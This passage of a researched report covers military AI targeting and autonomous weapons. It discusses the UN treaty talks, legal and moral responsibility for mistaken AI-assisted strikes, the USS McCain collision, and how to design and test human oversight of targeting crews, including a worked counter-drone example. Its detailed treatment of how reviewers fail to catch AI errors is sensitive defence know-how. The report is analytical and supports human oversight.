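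If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable under China's position, an off switch is enough to make it acceptable, even though the position sounds like support for a ban. The ten drones near Bakhmut might have fallen outside China's definition just because their software did not learn during the flight. NATO's principle is more useful to an operator because it states something the operator must be able to do. It is also harder to satisfy with a weapon that has no radio link.

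A force's internal rules can be stricter than these texts, none of which is an operating manual. The Israeli army says its analysts must examine every target independently, a more specific demand than any in the table. The officers who described 20-second checks of Lavender's names were in effect saying that the army did not enforce this requirement.

### Two more years in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. In 2023 their group of experts agreed that states need control over autonomous weapons to comply with international humanitarian law. The group also agreed that, where necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and train operators properly.

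Drafts from 2025 went further and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the word the United States prefers with the one campaigners prefer. The phrase makes both judgment and control necessary, but it doesn't specify whether control includes the power to abort an attack after launch, which is what the two camps disagree about. The commander of the munition over the farmland could argue that a time limit and a restriction to radars are enough control in that context, while an opponent could cite the truck beside the school as evidence that they are not.

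The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of the year. Instead, the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, Anews reports. It could become a binding protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the conference's agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

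Most governments had asked for more. In October, in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 163 of the UN's 193 members backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the committee decides by majority vote and can't compel anyone to negotiate. The Geneva talks require consensus, so any member of the convention can block a decision. This rule gives military powers a reason to stay in the talks, but also lets them limit the text to what they already do.

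The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions, set out in its 2021 position, would limit targets, time, area and scale, allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and require enough human supervision for someone to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

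These rules would settle several cases that the looser texts leave open. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones near Bakhmut would be illegal because they attacked soldiers directly. A munition that targets radars could be legal only if it had a working link and was not used over farmland with a school in it.

"Unpredictable" would still need a definition. The software that identified vans was reliable in its test but wrong about half of those it flagged in the town. A treaty would allow the software if states defined predictability by test results. To account for its performance in the town, states would have to require commanders to reassess a weapon's predictability for each place where they plan to use it.

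## Who answers when an AI-assisted attack goes wrong?

If a treaty required commanders to reassess a weapon in each place they use it, and one skipped the reassessment, it would be clear who had failed and at what. Few existing rules are that specific, and officials tend to give more general assurances. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. DiNapoli thinks the loop labels offer similar comfort, because they suggest that some human is accountable in the end. But that human may have made an honest mistake, and being accountable can mean anything from prison to a reprimand.

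Suppose software identifies a bakery as an ammunition store, an officer approves the strike, and it kills eight people on the night shift. This could raise several questions, each with its own test. A court might ask whether the officer committed a crime and whether the commander is responsible for it. The families might ask what the state owes them, and the army might ask whether anyone neglected a duty.

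### Four tests

Prosecutors who accuse the officer of a war crime must prove a guilty state of mind as well as the attack. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to direct an attack intentionally at civilians, or to launch one knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Knowledge includes being aware that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who honestly took the bakery for an ammunition store lacks this state of mind, however careless the mistake. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard, recklessness, in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the troops besieging Sarajevo, but it still excluded negligence.

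The less an AI system shows its users about a recommendation, the easier it is for them to claim an honest mistake and the harder it is to prosecute them. If the screen showed only "ammunition store, 94%", prosecutors would need evidence that the officer had reason to doubt it, such as a colleague's warning.

People who see the results in bulk have less of an excuse. If 4% of nominations are wrong and a commander has staff approve 1,000 of them without an effective check, about 40 strikes will hit the wrong place. The commander knows this, though not which 40, and could hardly call the resulting deaths unforeseeable. A court would still probably not find that the commander intended to attack civilians, since the commander wants every strike to hit a military target, and armies have always known that some of their shells would go astray.

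Command responsibility is a way to convict superiors over crimes that their subordinates commit. Prosecutors must show that the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known that they were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If the officer who approved the bakery as a target made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The software's error doesn't count as a crime either, because a machine can't commit one. The software's opacity therefore helps shield the commander from conviction as well as the officer.

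Commanders can still be guilty because of their own decisions. A commander who learns that the software misidentifies bakeries as ammunition stores, and still orders strikes on everything it nominates, cannot claim an honest mistake. Written complaints about bad nominations would be good evidence of what the commander knew.

A state can be responsible for an attack even if no individual is found guilty. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and it then owes full reparation. What soldiers do as soldiers counts as the state's conduct, even if they disobey orders. An attack is therefore still the state's conduct when an officer relies on an opaque recommendation from the army's software.

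Proving a breach is harder, because a mistaken attack is not always unlawful. To show that the army neglected a feasible precaution, someone has to establish which checks were possible and which it made. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI-enabled targeting reduces the opportunities for such checks, and treats the strike on the school in Minab as an example. If that is right, a state could breach its duty even though each member of staff checked as much as the schedule allowed.

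The bakers' families would still struggle to collect anything. Foreign courts generally can't try a state for what its army does in war, and the main American scheme for compensating foreigners excludes combat damage. Commanders can offer voluntary payments, but the families have no right to them.

Military discipline has the lowest threshold for holding someone responsible. In American military law, a person is guilty of dereliction if they had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, whether on purpose or through neglect. Courts-martial can try this as an offence, and commanders can also reprimand people or remove them from their posts without a trial. If an officer approves an AI recommendation without being able to see how the system reached it, whether that counts as dereliction depends on how the army has defined the officer's duty. An officer told only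 to "review nominations" has arguably done so by glancing at the screen. But if the duty is to compare each building with an image less than 30 days old, investigators can check whether the officer opened one.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Somebody approved the target in the bakery case, but philosophers first worried about machines that choose for themselves. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and influence what it does. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it follows, so in some cases neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

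Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this worry to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It has reasons for the attack, but not ones that could justify it. His argument runs as follows:

1. A just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for wrongful killings.
2. The designers are not responsible, because they built the weapon to make its own choices and warned the buyer that it might choose badly.
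3. The commander is not responsible, because the orders did not determine the choice of target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to fully control them but are too immature to bear responsibility themselves.

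*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, argues that Sparrow's picture of the machine is incoherent because it treats the machine as enough of an agent to take responsibility away from people but not enough of one to bear it. If the aircraft really makes decisions, it should be able to bear responsibility for them. If it doesn't, its behaviour comes from decisions that people made, and they can answer for those.

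Many critics instead reject the premise that commanders cannot be blamed for what a weapon does outside their control. A driver who falls asleep does not control the car when it leaves the road, but is to blame for setting off exhausted. Similarly, a commander can be to blame for launching a weapon without a good idea of what it would do. Schieman, who restates Sparrow's argument in a preprint, grants that people who release lethal robots are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots do.

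Sparrow anticipated this reply. He accepted that commanders answer for the risks of ordinary weapons, such as a shell that misses, but thought it unfair to make them answer for another agent's choices. His argument is weaker for a weapon with a known error rate. A commander who knows that 4 in 100 attacks will go wrong is in much the same position as one who knows how widely shells scatter. If there is no usable estimate, a commander who launches the weapon is at fault for launching it.

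That leaves cases in which everyone took proper care and the weapon still killed the wrong people. The law already treats such cases as accidents when they involve other weapons. A weapon that keeps learning could make them more common. Homeland Security Newswire describes one that adapts to battlefield data and then mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target. The commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it could each blame another. But the commander would have known that the weapon keeps learning and could have chosen a weapon without that feature.

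### Payment without guilt

State responsibility also answers part of the argument, since a state can owe reparation even if every individual is innocent. But paying reparation doesn't satisfy Sparrow's first premise, which requires someone who can justly be blamed for a killing.

In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious violations of international humanitarian law caused by their autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone is criminally liable. She pointed out that such a weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, as criminal liability would require. Domestic law handles similar problems through torts, which are wrongs that lead to compensation instead of punishment. When factories and railways injured many people without anyone meaning to, courts developed rules about who should pay. In 2022 Crootof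 extended her proposal to all civilian harm in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful and whatever the weapon.

The broader version has a practical advantage because the bakers' families would only have to show whose bomb it was, not find out how the army chose its target.

Payment could also encourage caution. Suppose a better map check costs $5 million and would prevent 100 civilian deaths. If a state must pay $100,000 for each death, the check saves it $10 million in compensation, so a state that cared only about money would buy it. At $5,000 for each death, the check saves only $500,000, and the same state would not buy it. The effect of war torts therefore depends on the amount owed for each death, and the states that would have to pay would also have to agree to that amount. War torts would also leave some families dissatisfied, since they may want an admission of wrongdoing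 as well as compensation.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, institutions often blame someone whether or not it is fair. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents with automated systems and found that blame can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains, the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator.

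The destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017 and lost ten sailors, shows how this can happen. Its computerised steering contained no AI, but it did divide control between people and software in a way that the crew poorly understood. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica, describe the last hour:

1. At about 4:35 in the morning the system gave another of its many false alarms. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted its automatic functions and ordered the helmsman to switch to backup manual mode.
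2. In the normal mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering could pass from one to the other. In backup mode, one station could take it alone.
3. About 45 minutes later, Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling and ordered a second sailor to handle the speed. During the change, the steering passed to the second sailor too, and neither noticed. The only sign was a small box of green text on the screen.
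4. The helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he called out that he had lost steering.
5. The change had also unlinked the two propellers. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, only the left one slowed, and the ship swung left into the tanker's path.

The collision happened 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call. The ship could have been steered throughout, and PassageMaker quotes a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that pressing an emergency override button would probably have prevented the collision.

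Prosecutors dropped a charge of negligent homicide against Sanchez, who pleaded guilty to "negligent dereliction of duty resulting in death" (Associated Press, 2018). He received a reprimand, lost $6,000 in pay and agreed to ask for retirement. Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler admitted that he had trained the bridge sailors inadequately, according to *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (USNI News, 2018). Miller and colleagues found that Butler had received less than an hour of instruction on the system. The manual on board was three years out of date, and senior officers had waived a requirement for a specially trained technician.

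In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the NTSB traced the probable cause above the crew, to the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. The board also faulted the touch-screen design. It recommended applying an established design standard to the controls and using backup mode only in emergencies.

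Sanchez was partly at fault. He chose the backup mode, changed the controls in heavy traffic, and rejected advice to put more sailors on watch. The Navy also disciplined several admirals in charge of the fleet. But as far as anyone knows, the blame never reached the people behind the steering system. The case fits Elish's idea best if the unfairness is that blame stopped short of them, rather than that the captain received some.

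Blaming an individual can also end an inquiry early. Task & Purpose's *The Navy Dodged More Terrible Headlines With McCain Skipper's Guilty Plea* points out that Sanchez's plea spared the Navy a public discussion of its training and staffing problems. The NTSB still examined them because its job is to find causes. American law keeps NTSB reports out of civil lawsuits for damages to separate the search for causes from decisions about who pays.

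Military AI can produce the same pattern. The file names the officer who approved the bakery as a target, but probably not the people who chose the display and the number of target nominations per hour. After a mistake by a Patriot battery, investigators could blame the crew for trusting software that the Army had trained them to trust. The same facts can create both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone, because when nobody is clearly at fault, it is easiest to blame the last person who used the system.

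### Sharing out the blame

In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Santoro argues that everyone in the chain is accountable, but not in the same way. Armed forces already distinguish mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing when they judge soldiers. He would extend these distinctions to the people who design, buy, test and deploy AI. An engineer who followed established protocols in good faith would be judged differently from one who ignored a known failure. The same would apply to a procurement officer who evaluated a system rigorously and one who didn't.

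The software that flagged vans as carrying fighters was right about 96% of those it flagged in a test but only half of those it flagged in a town, where a smaller share of vans carried fighters. A tester who knew this difference mattered and left it out of the report did something seriously wrong. A buyer who never asked how the test compared with a real town was negligent. A commander who read a clear warning and ignored it was reckless, while one who received no warning may have made an honest mistake.

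This approach is much better than asking only about the commander, because it puts some of the blame on people who had months to find the problem. In the *McCain* case, those who bought and approved the ship's controls might also have shared the blame.

Santoro is too optimistic, however, when he writes that the necessary legal frameworks already exist. Military justice mostly covers people in uniform, so it can apply to an officer who buys software but not usually to a company's engineer. Suing the company is difficult too, because in 1988 the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many design-defect claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. If a company changes its model every month, it may be unclear which version the government approved.

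The blame each person bears also may not add up to the whole harm. The tester might reasonably expect the buyer to ask about the vans, the buyer might expect the commander's staff to check, and the staff might rely on the test. Each has made only a small mistake, but together they have set 96 harmless vans on fire. To satisfy the tracing condition, a force could name an officer who must confirm before each deployment that the test conditions match the place where the system will be used, and who answers for that judgment. That officer would need the authority to refuse, or the post would become another crumple zone.

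Any grading also depends on proof of what each person knew at the time. Without that proof, investigators can't tell a tester who hid a problem from one who never saw it.

### A strike with no answer

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024). She told Bloomberg (2024) that Maven helped find possible targets but did not verify them, and that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end".

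One strike, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian that night, and in January 2025 the Air Force's chief of staff signed a letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family. His brother says they received no payment from the United States.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI caused the error. A CENTCOM spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI in the targeting process, but then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

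The first answer may mean only that nobody looked. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and writes that none examined the technology used to select the target. The second answer is harder to reconcile with Moore's account of a human check after every step. If people made those checks, either they left no record or the spokesperson could not find it.

The United States has accepted that its strike killed al-Rawi, so it can answer for his death even without the missing information. But without that information, no one can learn why he died. Software may have wrongly marked the car, which would be a reason to fix the software. Or the car may have been the right target, and a person may have failed to notice someone standing beside it, which would be a reason to change how people check for bystanders.

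It should be possible to keep such records. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. The notice would help investigators if it stayed with a target through to the strike. They would also need to know which reasons for the strike came from a person. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Claude is used within Maven to draft legal justifications for strikes, so a file could contain a careful argument that the approving officer never read.

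### The inspector general's review

The Pentagon had been building a system that would have kept some of these records. In August 2022 it adopted a plan with 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. Its internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), reported in May 2026 that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. That month, senior officials proposed cutting or ending the programme. As of April 2026 the secretary had announced no decision, but much of the work had stopped anyway.

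The Army stopped funding a data platform for reporting and recording civilian harm in a standard form after its developers had finished three of five planned releases. The platform had been due to enter use on 1 October 2025. The department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence needed it for three of the nine purposes that Congress had given the centre by law. Wes Bryant, who used to lead the centre's work on assessing civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the centre has been "a shell on paper" since March 2025.

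The inspector general also questioned whether the Joint Staff had done enough to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty. If "probable" means 60% to the analyst who labels a building and 90% to the officer who approves it, no one can tell from a record of the word what either of them believed.

The inspector general's review concluded that the U.S. Defense Department "may not comply" with the civilian harm policy that federal law requires it to have. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* goes further and says the review found actual violations. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but listed the recommendation as unresolved because the under secretary for policy disagreed that the department needed one.

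The review concerns civilian harm in general, and the platform would not necessarily have recorded which software helped to choose a target. But a force that doesn't reliably record whom it harmed can't work out how often its AI contributed. It may not even receive reports of the harm. The Intercept reported that after American forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to the command responsible and learned that the command had no way of handling it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the evidence to the Center of Excellence.

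For each human role, the table below lists who should answer and what evidence an investigator would need. The state answers for unlawful attacks in every case.

| Role | Who answers | For what | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver of each target | The approving officer | Ignoring a reason for doubt, or skipping a required check | What the screen showed, what else the officer opened, and for how long |
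| | Whoever set the workload and chose the display | Making a proper check impossible | Staffing orders, nominations per hour, and complaints from reviewers |
| Supervisor of a weapon that acts by itself | The operator | Failing to stop a fault that was visible in time | The weapon's mode, its alerts, and the seconds available |
| | Designers and trainers | Leaving the operator too little time, information or practice | Design decisions, test results and training records |
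| Pre-launch planner | The planner | Setting limits that did not suit the place | The limits, and the age of the information about the area |
| | Testers and buyers | Hiding or ignoring conditions in which the weapon fails | Test reports, and proof of who received them |
| Commander | The commander | Unlawful orders, reckless use of an unreliable system, or failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes | Orders, known error rates, earlier warnings, and what the commander did about them |

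## How can equipment and crews be designed around the human role?

An investigator can check whether an officer compared a bakery with a recent image only if somebody made the comparison part of the job, supplied the image and kept a record. A force has to make most of these decisions while it is still designing the equipment and planning the crew. One way to do so is to start from the person's task:

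1. **Name the task** as something a person does and others can observe. "Oversee the system" is too vague. "Compare each building with an image less than 30 days old, and reject it if the two disagree" is specific enough.
2. **Give the task to a post**, so that someone on every shift knows it is theirs.
3. **List what the post needs** in information, time, authority and skill.
4. **Build those things in** through the display, the weapon's timing, the orders and the staffing.
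5. **Test whether the person does the task** by giving them mistakes to find.

If the crew fails the test, the designers change whatever caused the failure and test again. If no design passes, the force has to choose a different task or stop using the weapon in that way.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four similar requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is roughly authority, and epistemic access is information. "Fitting intentions" adds that the overseer must want to do the job, which a designer could easily forget. An officer whose superiors complain about every delay may have the necessary information and authority and still approve everything.

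### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, sets out a method that cycles through analysis, design and evaluation. The method requires people to make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. Machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made.

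In the analysis phase, designers work through scenarios with soldiers and other people affected, and look for where values conflict. For example, a surveillance drone flying low may come across civilians, whose privacy conflicts with a thorough search. In the design phase, they choose a "team design pattern", a reusable way of dividing such a task. A person could watch the drone and take over when civilians appear. Or, before take-off, a person could forbid the drone to fly low over civilians, which leaves more time to think but relies on older information. Van Diggelen and colleagues would typically settle as much as possible beforehand and keep a way to make late changes.

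One proposal is to evaluate a team by whether its people feel in control, whether they have the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later consider the team's decisions ethical.

The researchers tried an early design with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where there had been an explosion in a block of flats. The imagined team had three soldiers and five unarmed robot dogs. Some soldiers said that human control mattered but should not mean approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing, and found it hard to tell whether a robot in view was friendly. The researchers turned these complaints into requirements for the next version, such as less communication and a better display of where each robot was and what it was doing.

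The trial shows that soldiers can find design problems before anyone builds the equipment. But it had only eight participants and no comparison group, and it gives no figure for how often they noticed a robot's mistake. The soldiers' complaint about approvals also points to a problem with the rule itself. If every decision that affects privacy or safety is a moral one, a person may have to make far too many of them.

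More recent work has expanded the method without testing it on crews in combat. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, ask designers to record the oversight task, the people who do it, the technology that supports them and the organisation around them. They separate real-time oversight from the slower work of spotting trends and enforcing rules. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated a proportionality assessment with the operator's expertise preset at 0.50 and the AI's competence at 0.40, so the simulation can show how the model behaves but not how an officer would.

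### Giving the reviewer something to check

Showing independent evidence beside the recommendation has the strongest case of any review device, because a reviewer who sees only the software's summary can't find an error in it. The evidence also has to be easy to use. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. A recent photograph of the bakery's shopfront would meet this condition, but 40 pages of intercepted messages would not.

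A better display can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes. People who missed these mistakes were often highly confident, and some missed them because they made only generic checks. Neither experiment was military, but both suggest that designers should show crews evidence that would expose a particular kind of mistake, and should test whether crews catch mistakes rather than rely on how in control they feel.

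The way a system asks for help also affects how well people decide. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which people controlling drones had to respond to requests to take over. They decided correctly 49% of the time with the basic request, 57% when the display added visual highlighting, and 68% when it also added a spoken message. They took about 3 seconds with every version, so the additions did not measurably slow them down, but almost a third of their decisions were still wrong with the best version.

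The evidence for displaying uncertainty is weaker. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), confidence scores don't consistently help people. A score can also mislead if conditions in the field differ from those in the test, as they did with the vans. A warning that the latest image of a site is seven years old may be more useful than a percentage, because the reviewer knows how to respond.

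### Making the reviewer stop and think

Designers can also interrupt automatic approval with cognitive forcing functions, such as a forced pause or a requirement to give a reason. *AI Watchdog* reports that withholding information, or having people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's, reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. A targeting display could therefore show an analyst the image before the software's label.

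Asking for a reason can help if the question is hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. But people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. Under pressure, an officer could paste the same sentence into every file or let a language model write the reason. A form would be harder to fill in without thinking if the officer had to identify which evidence contradicts the nomination and say where they looked for it.

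These devices can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three of these devices did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The result is worrying for armed forces because judging whether a person is dangerous is closer to targeting than most tasks in this research. A pause also achieves little if the reviewer has nothing new to look at.

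Annett and Giordano would reserve the interruption for decisions that need it. Their model, Synthesized Command and Control, requires human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that others can audit. A checkpoint might apply whenever a target moves into a town or the estimate of civilian harm passes a limit. They report no trial of the model, and if the software determines when a threshold has been crossed, failing to detect the family next door would also mean failing to trigger the checkpoint.

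### Limits, logs and retraining

Capping the number of nominations each officer receives per hour protects the time needed to check each one. For people who supervise several machines, limiting the number of machines may be the wrong approach. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of people overseeing delivery drones, argues that the number of aircraft per person is unlikely to be what limits performance in that highly automated system. As with fan-out, the workload depends on how often the machines need attention and for how long, so a force should base the cap on the workload in a busy hour.

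Automatic expiry cancels an approval after a set time or a change in circumstances. The argument for it is that the chance that civilians have moved close to a target grows with every minute, as it did for the loitering munition. This argument relies more on arithmetic than on experiments. People may renew expired approvals by reflex, so renewal should require a new image or report.

Logs allow investigators to reconstruct a decision, which the US military could not do for the strike in al-Qaim. A useful log records the software version, what the screen showed, and what else the officer opened and for how long. A log can't stop the attack it describes, and it can be too long to use. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed list of an agent's steps.

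Retraining matters because an update can change the mistakes software makes, leaving a crew watching for the old ones. But training does not guarantee better results. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes an experiment in which human-machine teams trained in coordination communicated better and showed more trust than a control group, but did not outperform it. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in performance.

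Buyers also have to plan for updates. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's software-buying rules to a hypothetical targeting program. Among other things, it checks whether material changes in the data, model, code or operating conditions trigger a new authorisation. It finds the guidance on data only partly adequate, because the guidance sets no specific requirements for labelling quality or for data that a program could later use for retraining.

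### Two mistakes with a border laser

Recent events in Texas show that a weapon can have good safeguards against one kind of mistake but not against the kind that happens. Fort Bliss, a US Army post, has an airfield beside El Paso's civil airport, which handles about 100 flights a day (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser*, 2026). In February 2026, border officers near the post fired a laser at what they believed was a drug cartel's drone. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reports that the target appears to have been a party balloon. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, had not completed a safety review of the laser and stopped flights for about eight hours. Medical flights had to divert to an airport 45 miles away.

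On 25 February, soldiers used the same kind of laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, also in Texas, and it turned out to belong to the border agency (date from Reuters' *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*). The agency had not told the Pentagon that its drone would be there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*.

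The laser runs automatic checks whenever an operator presses the fire button, and it won't fire if any check fails. In Military Times' *US military eyes high-energy ‘laser dome’ for domestic air defense* (2026), an executive of its maker, AV, gives five examples, including whether the laser is pointing away from protected zones and whether it has locked on to a target. The FAA tested the system in March and approved its use in April, after concluding that it did not increase the risk to the flying public (Demirjian, in *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace*).

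None of AV's five examples concerns who owns the target, so a laser locked on to a government drone could pass them all if it were aimed well away from the airport. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* warns that this kind of automation, which acts once every indicator is green, is risky in circumstances its designers did not foresee. According to AVweb's *Military Downs Customs and Border Protection Drone*, members of Congress complained that the White House had sidestepped a bill to train counter-drone operators and improve coordination. Coordination looks like the more urgent need here, since even a well-trained soldier can't recognise a flight that nobody has announced.

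### A battery beside an airfield

Suppose an army base next to a civil airfield defends itself against drones with small interceptor missiles. Software tracks objects by radar and flags some as possibly hostile, but the missiles launch only after a person approves, so a human is in the loop.

The designers first define the human task, then assign it to an identification officer with no other duties. For each proposed target, the officer must use evidence other than the battery's radar to find out whether it is a crewed aircraft, a friendly drone or something harmless, and refuse the shot if it is. If the evidence is unclear, the commander's orders set how sure the crew must be before it fires.

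A typical drone flies at 25 metres a second, and the radar first tracks it 3 kilometres away. The interceptor has to hit it at least 500 metres from the base and takes 5 seconds to get there, and the software takes another 5. This leaves the officer (3,000 − 500) / 25 − 5 − 5 = 90 seconds for checks. A check takes about 30 seconds, so one officer can check three drones that arrive together. If the drones fly twice as fast, the officer has 40 seconds and can check only one.

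| Need | What the designers build in |
|---|---|
| Information | A camera that works independently of the radar, the control tower's live traffic picture, and a list of friendly drone flights that every local agency must keep up to date |
| Time | No more than three tracks at once for each officer, or one if the drones are fast |
| Authority | A launcher that can't fire without the officer's approval, and a rule that only the battery commander can overrule a refusal |
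| Skill | Practice with local traffic, including gliders, medical helicopters and aircraft whose transponders have failed |
| Motive | No penalty for a refusal made in good faith |

The display shows the camera image before the software's label. The officer then selects the piece of evidence that supports the decision. This takes a second or two, and the choice is logged. Approval expires after 15 seconds or as soon as the object turns sharply. A typical drone covers 375 metres in 15 seconds. Like the laser, the launcher can't fire towards the runway or the approach path. After any software update, the crew has to train and pass the test again before the new version goes into use.

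### Sixty false tracks

Trainers can test crews by planting mistakes in cases where they already know the right answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgment in science, uses the same principle. The tester establishes the right answer independently, introduces one known error, and records whether the reviewer finds it.

Over several months, the trainers run exercises with no live missiles. They mix 60 false tracks with 240 simulated enemy drones and don't tell the crews how many tracks are false. The software labels the false tracks hostile, although they represent aircraft, friendly drones or balloons. The crews catch 45 of the 60 false tracks, or 75%.

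Another 60 tracks would probably give a slightly different result, so the commander needs a range. With *p* for the catch rate, *n* for the number of false tracks and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, a standard formula (Wilson's) is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 60, this gives about 63% to 84%. What the commander can conclude depends on the standard, which should be set before the test:

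| Required catch rate | Result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Met, because the whole range is above it | Look at which tracks the crews missed before fielding the battery |
| 70% | Unclear, because the range includes it | Test more: at a steady 75%, it would take about 320 false tracks to settle the matter |
| 90% | Not met, because the whole range is below it | Redesign |

The commander also needs to know how often the crews refused to fire at real threats, since a crew that refused every shot would catch all 60 mistakes. If they wrongly refused 12 of the 240 enemy drones, or 5%, they can clearly tell real threats from false tracks, but they still approve about one false track in four. If the software produces 12 false tracks a year in real use, the battery would fire at about three of them, and the commander could not treat the officer as the only safeguard.

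An acceptable average can also hide a dangerous weakness:

| What the false track represented | Slipped in | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 20 | 19 |
| Friendly drone | 20 | 18 |
| Light aircraft with a failed transponder | 20 | 8 |

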